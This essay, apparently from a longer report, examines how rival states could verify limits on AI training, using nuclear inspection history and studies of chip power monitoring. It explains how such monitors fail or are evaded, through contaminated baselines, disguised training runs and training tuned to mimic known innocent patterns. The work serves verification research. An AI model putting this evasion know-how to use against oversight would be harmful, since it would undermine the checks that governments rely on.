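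The inspectors also gave information away by accident. They carried maps that the United States had drawn from secret satellite images, and American analysts had made up their own numbers for the buildings. The inspectors were forbidden to show the Iraqis these maps, but did so almost at once. From then on, Iraqi officials used the American numbers when they answered questions. When documents with the original Iraqi numbers turned up, the officials refused to say which buildings they referred to, and the inspectors often couldn't work it out. The maps would also have shown Iraq which buildings its opponents had noticed.

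But a question can provoke a reaction that the verifier can see. As soon as the first nuclear team left Tuwaitha in May 1991, the Iraqis dug up large discs they had buried nearby, and reconnaissance aircraft or satellites photographed them. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. When the second team asked to see the camp where the equipment had gone, guards kept the inspectors out for three days and the equipment vanished. The team then went to another camp without warning. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and two others drove after it and photographed the lorries.

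A verifier can give away less by demanding a complete declaration before it shows any evidence, asking about sites it doesn't suspect as well as those it does, and watching all of them afterwards. If US officials asked China about 30 data centres but suspected only three, Chinese officials would learn much less than if they were asked about those three alone.

### The case for detailed reports

The opposing argument is that a detailed declaration gives outsiders claims to test. A state that describes its sites commits itself to dozens of facts, and each must fit the others and whatever outsiders can measure. If the state says nothing, a strange observation doesn't contradict anything it has declared.

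Tarmiya is a small example. Iraq said the site made electrical transformers. The first inspectors to visit it had no proof of anything else, but they saw a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which no transformer factory would need. American veterans of the wartime bomb project later studied photographs from the visit and helped identify the site's real purpose. Iraq's declaration had given the inspectors something specific to compare with what they saw.

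A longer declaration also makes it harder for a state to control what it reveals. Kelley reports that Iraq inadvertently disclosed a centrifuge factory at Al Furat that Western intelligence had not known about. Maintaining the false story also took a lot of work. To hide its success in building missile engines, Iraq falsified records of manufacture and testing, understated imports and misdescribed machine tools. Everyone who helped could have exposed the deception, and once Kamel defected, Iraq could no longer maintain its account.

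Laboratory analysis contradicted North Korea's 1992 declaration. The country had told the IAEA that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and analysed the particles. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The particles indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

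North Korea had given a quantity and a date for its plutonium, so the IAEA could say exactly what was wrong. If North Korea had described the plutonium only as "some experiments", the same particles would have been consistent with its account. The agency then demanded a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. Kelley says it has hardly ever used its right to do this. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The discrepancy showed that the declaration was false, but the IAEA could not determine from it how much plutonium was missing.

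South Africa is the best example of an honest declaration that inspectors could test. It joined the treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Two years later it announced that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the programme, and granted every request to visit other industrial and scientific organisations. The inspectors also had access to people and surviving records. They spent hundreds of working days reconciling what the enrichment plants had produced with what South Africa still held or had used, to check whether the declaration was complete as well as correct.

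Inspectors once found unexpected traces of enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives. With good records and access to the staff, they traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. Without that innocent explanation, the traces might have looked like proof of cheating.

Even so, the work was slow. The IAEA finished checking the original report in 1995 but formally concluded only in 2010 that South Africa had declared everything. The weapons were harder to check than the uranium because South Africa had destroyed them and most of the records about them. Kelley says South Africa's statements about the weapons proved true "as far as could be determined". His first lesson for future inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it.

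A report doesn't always leave a cheating state better off than silence. North Korea's precise figures hurt it because inspectors could take samples. Nobody could measure the Bismarck, so Germany's precise figure for the ship did it no harm. If a rival accepts data-centre reports without measuring anything, a cheating government benefits from filling them with detail. Once the rival has meters and trusted records, each added detail gives it another chance to catch the government.

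### The denial that came too late

In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons, which was largely true. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, records forbidden work on missiles while inspectors were away between 1999 and 2002. But Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. UN teams had unrestricted access and made more than 350 visits in the first two months of renewed inspections, according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003). The IAEA documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

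Iraq had made its own denial very hard to confirm. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons, and in 1997 it told the Security Council that this had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody foresaw a need to prove it. Without records, inspectors could not tell whether a missing weapon had been destroyed or was still hidden. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq's many false statements in the early years had made it "almost impossible" for Iraq to remove the suspicion that more weapons remained. The scholar Gudrun Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, argues that years of admitting only what inspectors would have found anyway ruined Iraq's later attempts to come clean.

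Bayes' rule shows how lasting the damage can be. Suppose past lies have reduced a rival's confidence in a denial to 5%. If the inspection results are four times as likely when the denial is true as when it is false, the rival's confidence should rise only to about 17%. But better evidence might not have changed the outcome in 2003. Kelley's inspection team concluded that much of the intelligence it received in 2002 repeated suspicions the team had settled ten years earlier, and that nobody in Washington cared about its work as long as the work justified sanctions.

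Small true details may earn trust for a lie, but Iraq's case shows that an exposed lie also makes a state harder to believe when it later tells the truth. The four-step argument leaves this out. A government that breaks a limit on training and then stops would face Iraq's problem if it had wiped the records of what its chips did. It could show inspectors empty racks or chips serving customers, but it could not show them that the forbidden model no longer existed.

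### When declared work sets the standard

UNSCOM depended on Iraq's account of its past even for routine monitoring, because it needed to know what Iraq had built, and how, to decide which factories to watch. In April 1995 it warned that gaps in this account would leave it unsure whether it was monitoring the right things. By June it was ready to consider moving its missile and chemical investigations to routine monitoring. Two months later Kamel defected, and UNSCOM realised that Iraq's main declaration of March 1992 had been a fraud.

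A study of November 2026 examines a similar dependence in AI. Earlier power-measurement studies taught a program to recognise training from examples. Kimpson instead used the operator's declared work as the baseline, the record of permitted activity against which a verifier compares later measurements:

1. The verifier clamps a current probe to a chip's power supply and records the chip while it does only its declared work. Here that meant reading users' prompts, generating replies and standing idle.
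2. A program learns what five-second stretches of this work look like. It needs no examples of training.
3. The verifier sets an alarm threshold, using further recordings of declared work.
4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when at least three of five consecutive stretches look too unfamiliar.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200. On the test day, episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes alternated with the declared replies. With a sound baseline, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

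A detailed declaration makes hidden training harder to disguise, because an operator who has declared "we only serve this model" must make the training look like that particular work and not just unlike training in general. The method also gives an honest operator a reason to declare everything. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, which may not be training.

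The results also show how much the monitor depends on the baseline, which can fail in two ways. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms over honest work. This can happen if the inspectors forget to record some of the kinds of work that the operator declares. In one test, the baseline left out two of the three declared kinds, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was really idle. The monitor was useless in that state, but the verifier could see that something was wrong and record the baseline again.

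In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms over honest work. A contaminated baseline, one that contains activity it should not, can cause this. The verifier would see no alarms, just as at an honest site, so their absence is not evidence that the monitor works. The operator could cause this failure because the recording takes place on its own chips. In this case, the declared work helps the deceiver far more than a false sentence in a report would, because it changes what the monitor treats as normal.

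Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the baseline recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. They should record on several days, because a baseline from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days. They should also test the monitor with declared work left out of the recording, and with training they run themselves. If the monitor misses this known training, they have discovered a silent failure. The known training has to closely resemble what an operator would hide, because a monitor that passes an easier test could still miss the hidden work. Trusting the baseline is also a problem for inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a template, because somebody first has to show that the template is genuine.

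The experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator's disguises did not adapt to the detector. The test day contained less than half an hour of declared replies without hidden training, too little to establish how often a busy site would cause false alarms. Across replies and idle time, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on all 15,000 chips of the running example would raise about 1,700 false alarms an hour, and probes on ten randomly chosen chips would raise about 27 a day. A real site might serve dozens of models, and the inspectors would have to record them all.

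### Which kinds of reliance are dangerous

| What the verifier relies on | Case | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The declared list as the limit of the search | Iraq before 1991 | Evidence from outside the list, and the right to visit other places |
| Accurate entries as proof that nothing is missing | Iraq's missiles | A separate search, such as a count of chips |
| A figure that it cannot measure | The Bismarck | Its own measurement, or a range that allows for understatement |
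| Visits on a known timetable | Iraq's plan for November 1990 | Unannounced visits and continuous recording |
| The declarer's account of what is normal | UNSCOM before August 1995; a contaminated baseline | A baseline recorded under the verifier's control, and tests with known violations |

In all five cases, the state that might be cheating controls something that the verifier treats as settled. Independent evidence helps most, because the state cannot adjust all of it. Two meters that depend on the operator's readings are not independent, and neither are two government reports based on the same company's log.

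The verifier should therefore set aside part of its budget for checks outside the declaration. In the example of the five declared data centres, it might reserve a third of its visits for places that the government did not list. That would leave fewer visits for the declared sites, so the verifier would probably rely more on meters there.

Unannounced checks are useful even when they find nothing, as long as the operator cannot predict them. Iraq tried to continue some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, and UNMOVIC reports that Iraq stopped once continuous monitoring was in place. But surprise is difficult on another state's territory. UN inspectors in Iraq drove themselves and took roundabout routes, while people in government cars followed them and radioed their direction. In Libya, government drivers took inspectors everywhere, so surprise was practically impossible.

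The last row of the table deserves the most caution, because nothing may look wrong for years. Letting an operator record its own baseline saves inspectors a few days but risks making all later measurements worthless. If the two sides cannot agree on who controls the recording, the verifier should give no weight to the absence of alerts from the monitor and rely on methods that do not need a baseline.

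### Where the old cases fit AI badly

Late disclosure works less well for AI because chips, unlike plutonium, keep no trace of their past. South Africa opened its nuclear programme two years after dismantling it and still convinced inspectors. A state that disclosed a training run after finishing it, with no trusted records, would probably fail to convince them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can independently validate the physical measurements used in nuclear verification, but that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

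A verifier of AI may also depend more on the other side's reports. In Iraq, the governments that ignored the declarations relied on photographs and purchase records. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that satellites and spies give one state little reliable knowledge of what another's computers are calculating, and therefore finds cooperative methods the most promising. If the only good evidence about a data centre comes from instruments that its operator agreed to install, the operator has more opportunities to shape that evidence.

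The inspectors who exposed Iraq could go anywhere and question anyone because Iraq had lost a war. Nobody could impose those terms on Washington or Beijing, and UNMOVIC doubts that future inspections could follow that model. Ansari notes that the IAEA operates with the consent of its member states, and that an equivalent body for AI would have the same limits. The discoveries of 1991 to 1995 are therefore weak evidence of how much deception a rival could uncover under a negotiated agreement.

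Surprise inspections would also work differently for AI. Iraq needed nearly a hundred lorries to move its magnets, and inspectors could chase them, but an operator can stop a training run before inspectors get through the gate. An unannounced visit could still reveal unlisted chips, but continuous recording would be better at catching forbidden work on listed ones.

An AI verifier with the right data and a trusted cluster can repeat an hour of a declared training run and compare the result, whereas nobody could repeat ten years of South African enrichment to see whether the plant would produce the same uranium. For declared runs, a detailed AI report might therefore be easier to contradict than a nuclear one, provided the verifier received the hashes while the run was under way.

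The historical record is also biased, because it contains only the deceptions that somebody discovered. Iraq's came to light after it lost a war, the Soviet Union's after scientists defected, and Germany's plans for the Bismarck after its defeat. A government whose false reports fooled everyone would look honest in the record. These cases show how deception through reports can work and what has exposed it, but not how often it succeeds.

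## What inspection reveals, and whether rivals would accept it

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, but the United States and China would each have to choose to admit the other's, knowing that inspectors checking for forbidden training may notice other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They don't think fear of secret cheating can explain why states fail to agree on limits, because a state can always prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. But that access may also show the other side how to defeat the state being inspected.

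### The condition for an agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check that it doesn't. An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that the inspected state would rather comply than cheat.
- **Security:** what the inspections reveal must not be so useful that the inspecting state would rather exploit it, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

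An agreement is therefore possible only if:

**least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness that is safe for the inspected state**

In the earlier penalty example, the rival had to detect more than three in four violations. Suppose the rival also values the agreement at 10 units and would break it to exploit anything worth more. The figures below are invented.

| Access | Chance of detecting a violation | Value to the rival of whatever else it learns |
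|---|---|---|
| Power meters only | 50% | 2 units |
| Meters, plus re-running of records in a sealed facility | 80% | 6 units |
| Inspectors free to go anywhere | 95% | 20 units |

Only the sealed facility meets both requirements. Meters alone would not deter cheating, and inspectors who could go anywhere would learn too much. If the facility leaked secrets worth 12 units, no option would work, even if both governments sincerely wanted the limit.

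States can skip inspections when they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". A limit on AI training resembles the aircraft case, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what its chips compute.

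Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out to protect himself, while American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams. Officials could repeat the Americans' mistake under an AI agreement that presumed guilt whenever a state refused access.

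The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology. The final treaty was narrower. AMC Insights (2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans had also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

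In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Both would save the cost of arming, and neither would lose any security. That is too optimistic for AI, because training a large model can also earn its owner a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out limits that sacrifice civilian benefits, such as a ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have made armies easier to check but badly hurt the economy.

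### What an inspector of AI might learn

The conflict is worse when the restricted activity looks like ordinary business and takes place next to other secrets. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, two cases that Vaynman and Volpe compared in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A cluster is big and stays in one place, like a silo. But it may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers in the same week, much as a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

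| What the verifier might ask for | How it would help | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and locations | Sets a ceiling on what each site could compute | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis, and where to attack it |
| Utilisation and power records | Show whether declared work explains the chips' activity | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable its equipment is |
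| Training code and data | Allow the verifier to repeat part of a run | Methods that the rival's own companies could copy |
| Model weights | Allow the verifier to test the model | The finished model, ready to run |
| Access to military computing | Rules out a forbidden run there | Which sites do military work, and of what kind |

Baker and colleagues consider the first row much less sensitive than the code and weights. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

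Daley is more worried about dull records, such as power readings. A year of these readings, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could infer from the readings later, with better AI. If the readings are stored, a verifier could search them again in 2028, both for cheating it missed in 2027 and for secrets.

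The same inspection may harm one country more than the other. Coe and Vaynman expect a state that controls its press and keeps sensitive work in government facilities to lose more from inspection, because outsiders know less about it to begin with. By that reasoning, China would lose more than the United States. But if American laboratories have better training methods, they have more to lose from an inspector who sees their code.

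### Proving a result without showing the data

One way to protect these secrets is to let a computer do the looking. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that an inspector remembers whatever he happens to see, whereas engineers can write a program that keeps nothing except the agreed result. Chip makers already sell a version of this called confidential computing. To test a laboratory's model, the two sides would proceed as follows:

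1. The laboratory supplies its model and the verifier supplies its test, both encrypted.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test, and allow only that program to use their data.
3. The chip runs the program and hides the data from both of them.
4. The chip signs the result, which confirms that it came from the agreed program.

The verifier also needs to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model could help to make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a laboratory that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. The British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried out an exchange in which each party kept its data private. Harack thinks the existing technology is good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand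 an attack by the United States or China.

Even with a perfect chip, the answers themselves would reveal information. Each "pass" or "fail" carries one bit, so a thousand answers carry 125 bytes, far too little to steal a one-terabyte model. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether a site did any work for the navy, so the two governments would have to limit the questions as well as the length of the answers.

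Baker and colleagues suggest that the program enforce some limits, such as letting the verifier run the model but not read its weights. A fixed list of questions is the safest for the laboratory but the easiest to prepare for. An investigator who could follow up a strange result would find more violations, but would also have more chances to extract secrets. Daley wants engineers to measure how much information leaks over many questions, and the inspected side to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability and considers it unproven against a hostile state.

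### Sealed clusters and shared devices

Re-running part of a training run exposes more than a test does, because the machine that repeats the work needs the weights, code and data. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster with divided control. The verifier would provide and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The laboratory's side would control the room around them, blocking cables and radio signals, supervising the operators, searching people for storage devices as they left, and checking how much information went out.

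A guard could still take a bribe, though laboratories already run that risk in their own data centres. Harack would put the cluster in a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. That building would hold the secrets of rival laboratories, making it an obvious target for intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

Meters and network taps raise a similar problem inside the operator's building. The operator may suspect that a meter hides a transmitter or could sabotage the chips, while the verifier may suspect that somebody has altered it to ignore training. If either is right, the device is worse than useless to that side. Baker and colleagues suggest several precautions:

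- Both countries use the same design, which they keep as simple as possible, publish and perhaps develop together.
- The operator watches the devices being made, scans them on arrival and takes some apart.
- The operator limits what each device can send, in most cases by keeping it off the internet.
- The verifier seals the devices in cases that show signs of tampering, and its inspectors, accompanied by the operator's staff, examine a random sample.

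Dismantling some of the meters works well against widespread tampering. If a rival had bugged 10 of 100 meters, dismantling 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of exposing at least one. If it had bugged only one, the chance would be 20%, and one bug may be enough for spying. The limits on communication therefore matter more to the operator than dismantling does, because a bugged meter that cannot send messages is of little use for spying.

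Rivals are more likely to accept simple inspection devices than complicated ones. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both trusted, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it. A probe that measures electric current has far fewer places to hide something than a processor that analyses network traffic.

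A third party could also inspect both governments, see everything and report only whether each was complying. This would remove the conflict in theory, but Coe and Vaynman note that both sides must believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival has not infiltrated it, and the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq gives governments a reason to fear infiltration. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report, advises a precaution that requires no trust, which is for states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can, so that inspectors have less to see by accident.

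### How close the technology is

The Oxford report finds that states could verify many AI agreements with existing hardware, and others after a few years of serious work. Those it rates as verifiable today are mostly milder ones, such as agreements to pool money and chips for a joint project. It rates rules on what data centres compute, which would include the limit in the running example, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of effort. It predicts that verification for AI-enabled weapons will remain limited even then.

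The five-year estimate rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover that work. It deserves more weight than an estimate that ignores these difficulties, but it still depends on equipment that nobody has built.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. They still expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress in areas such as analysing network traffic, recognising faked training records and building trusted clusters. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though they work badly in a state that frightens its employees.

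Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Chips that report their own location would need new hardware, whereas inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Some forms of access reveal little. They propose, for example, rewiring a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the traffic of a large training run. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers, or about 31 years at the faster 8-bit speed used in the earlier examples. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

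Most access reveals more than that. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, cameras and visitors improve detection by exposing more, and Baker's group and the Oxford researchers want technology that improves detection while exposing less. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have already decided to cooperate, so their argument is a good answer to the technical objection that checking is impossible before 2031, but it doesn't address a government's refusal to let foreigners in.

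The three reports are not independent. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report. The reports largely agree on the facts. Nobody with an interest in defeating the equipment has yet tested most of it.

### Whether either government would agree

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley recalls that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

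He expects something worse with AI, because each attempt to solve the problem can aggravate it:

1. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to restrict access.
2. Restricted access leaves more doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis by AI speeds this up, since it helps a verifier find both violations and secrets. Daley also doubts that the leading state would accept monitoring if it believed that a large enough lead would last. It would gain little by warning its rival of its progress, though the rival would welcome the warning. He thinks a deal is more plausible if neither side is sure of keeping a lead, but only a modest deal in which each declares its large training runs and lets the other check them, with no cap on what either trains.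 Such a deal would still need some monitoring, but it would require less of both governments than the limit in the running example.

Other American sceptics object to any binding limits. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing but signing nothing, arguing that nobody can tell whether an AI programme complies with the rules. It cites two precedents. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s after the other signatories had planned their fleets around them. The first example supports verification, since the convention had none. The second is a stronger objection, because inspectors cannot stop a state from leaving openly. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless count the naval treaties as a partial success, because the treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

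NIPP (2026), another American think tank, argues that AI shouldn't be treated as a weapon that states can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over chips, factories, energy and talent. Chips can be counted, so this objection doesn't rule out verification. But it explains why a government might see a limit on training as a limit on its whole economy. Coe and Vaynman's model omits this kind of economic cost.

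The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that President Trump refused such cooperation in early October, a week after he and Xi had agreed on a dialogue about AI. Neither that dialogue nor the later understanding on military decisions includes inspectors.

The Chinese scholar Dong Ting makes a case for verification that many American researchers would recognise. Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to build tools that make trust less necessary, including tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights. Diplomats often say that the two countries should rebuild trust before they cooperate, but Dong thinks this is the wrong order, since Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without trusting each other first.

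Dong differs from most American authors on who should set the standards. Beijing sees tests designed by American institutions around American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, while Washington sees little value in a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. Dong therefore wants both countries to design the checks together, and accepts that each must assume the other will try to cheat. But Dong, a professor at Tsinghua, does not say in the article that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and cannot promise that it would. Shih and colleagues also argue that verification could allow more cooperation, but they too have no commitment from either government.

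Neither China nor the United States yet has a law giving even its own outside experts ongoing access to AI laboratories. Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, that no independent evaluator in China has a right to follow a model through its development. In the United States, such access depends on companies' promises. A government that has not required its companies to admit its own experts is unlikely to make them admit a rival's.

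Some people who work with the secrets in question want a way to control the pace of AI development. In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to do this, but employees can't give a foreign state access to their companies. Political change might do more. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from a change of leader or domestic unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Baker and colleagues expect a serious AI accident or attack to have a similar effect, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons. In either case, governments could only use equipment that had already been built and tested.

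### Surveillance and concentrated power

People with no military secrets may also have reason to object. To check that a data centre serves only customers, a verifier may need to re-run some of the customers' questions. In the gateway design described earlier, the verifier receives only hashes, but the operator must keep the questions and answers for weeks in case the verifier asks for them. A government could demand those stored conversations for its own purposes. A state that acquired better lie detectors for treaty interviews could also use them on its critics.

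Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could expose private information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Their main safeguard is to monitor only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exempt universities, small companies and home computers. This safeguard may not last. Scher and Thiergart expect that verifiers may have to watch even fairly small data centres once developers can spread such work over many of them.

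Some designs would control chips as well as monitor them. A chip could slow down unless it regularly received permission to continue, so whoever granted permission could cripple another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. Alternatively, the operator's own chips could grant the permissions while the verifier watched. The verifier would then know about every large job but couldn't block any of them.

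Verification also becomes easier when fewer countries own the chips, because fewer governments have to take part. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest concentrating chips, for example through export controls. Dong complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" already protect chosen companies and make export controls look respectable. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research. India or Brazil might reasonably ask who would check the two leaders. Requiring several parties to approve enforcement would reassure them only if they were among those parties.

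## Acting on uncertain evidence in time

If the two governments accepted meters and inspectors, one of them would eventually receive an alarm. Its officials would have to decide what the alarm meant and how to respond, perhaps while a forbidden run was still under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* distinguishes the work of analysts, who turn raw data into a picture of what the other state is doing, from that of political leaders, who then judge whether that picture amounts to a violation. The leaders need judgement because a treaty's wording may be unclear and analysis never removes all uncertainty.

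An alarm from a power meter shows that a building's electricity use has a rhythm like that of training, which is far from enough to prove that a state has broken the one-year limit. The cause may be a bulk job for customers, a training run that the operator declared, or an undeclared run far below 10²⁶ operations. Even if the run is above the limit, the government may not have known about it.

### How much to believe an alarm

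A detector that catches 96% of cheats is not right 96% of the time when it raises an alarm. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of honest periods. Imagine a test with the same two rates that gives one verdict on each of 10,000 sites:

| Share of sites that cheat | Cheating sites with an alarm | Honest sites with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
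|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 480 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | About 10 of 10 | About 100 of 9,990 | 9% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows. But when cheating is rare, there are so many honest sites that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the cheating sites caught.

Nobody knows the true share for AI, so officials have to guess. The Congressional Research Service notes that such guesses may reflect the political climate. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to cheat and imagined elaborate ways it might. In 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Two officials with these opposing attitudes could see the same alarm, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still disagree about whether cheating at the site was likely.

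A second piece of evidence can bring them much closer together. If records of the site's network traffic also look wrong, and that test has the same error rates as the first, the 9% rises to about 90% and the 83% to more than 99%. This works only if the two tests are independent. Two meters on the same cable, for example, would not be independent.

### Turning many alarms into one verdict

If each five-minute period were judged separately, the simulated meter would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site. If the errors are independent, the site would have only about one day in 18 without a false alarm. The five declared data centres would produce more than 5,000 false alarms a year, too many for officials to send a diplomatic note about each.

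Kimpson and colleagues therefore let the evidence accumulate:

1. They compare each period's score with those of 5,000 simulated periods without a large training run, and calculate *p*, roughly the share that scored at least as high.
2. They convert *p* into a weight, **1 ÷ (2√p)**. A period in the top 1% gets a weight of 5, and an average one gets about 0.7.
3. They multiply the weights together as the periods pass, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

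At an honest site the weights average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. During an obvious training run, the product grows very fast. A period that outscores all 5,000 simulated ones has a weight of about 35, so two in a row would trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

Disguised runs take longer to detect. One disguise hid training in 55% of individual periods, but the combined test caught 68% of those runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six hours. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. At an 87% detection rate and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an alarm would be right about 98% of the time if 5% of sites cheat, and just under half the time if 0.1% do.

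The one-in-1,000 guarantee depends on errors in different periods being independent. A faulty controller might produce a misleading rhythm for weeks, which is another reason to set the threshold from the site's own records. A list of each site's innocent rhythms would be of limited help, because Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one of them.

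### Which violations matter

Runs of 1.01 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations would both break the limit in the running example, but the first would bring the violator almost no benefit. Arms control officials call a violation militarily significant if it could undermine another party's security. For AI, "strategically significant" is a better term, since a model might matter for espionage or economic power as well as weapons. Here, a strategically significant violation is one that would give a state an advantage its rival could not offset in time.

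American officials argued for years about whether verification had to detect violations that were not militarily significant. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union might break provisions even where this created no military risk, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. Its standard of "effective verification" therefore covered lesser violations too.

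In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. According to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005), Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. Baker's addition would be useful for AI. If five sites each exceeded a computing limit by 2%, the excess would be trivial, but the state might be testing what its rival notices.

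SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 study from a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the Soviet Union's public concern was the opposite, namely how much inspection it would tolerate. It attributes the American dispute largely to military doctrine. People who thought small changes in large arsenals made no difference were content with adequate verification, while those who valued even a slight superiority wanted more. The study concludes that the only workable standard was to detect significant violations in time to respond.

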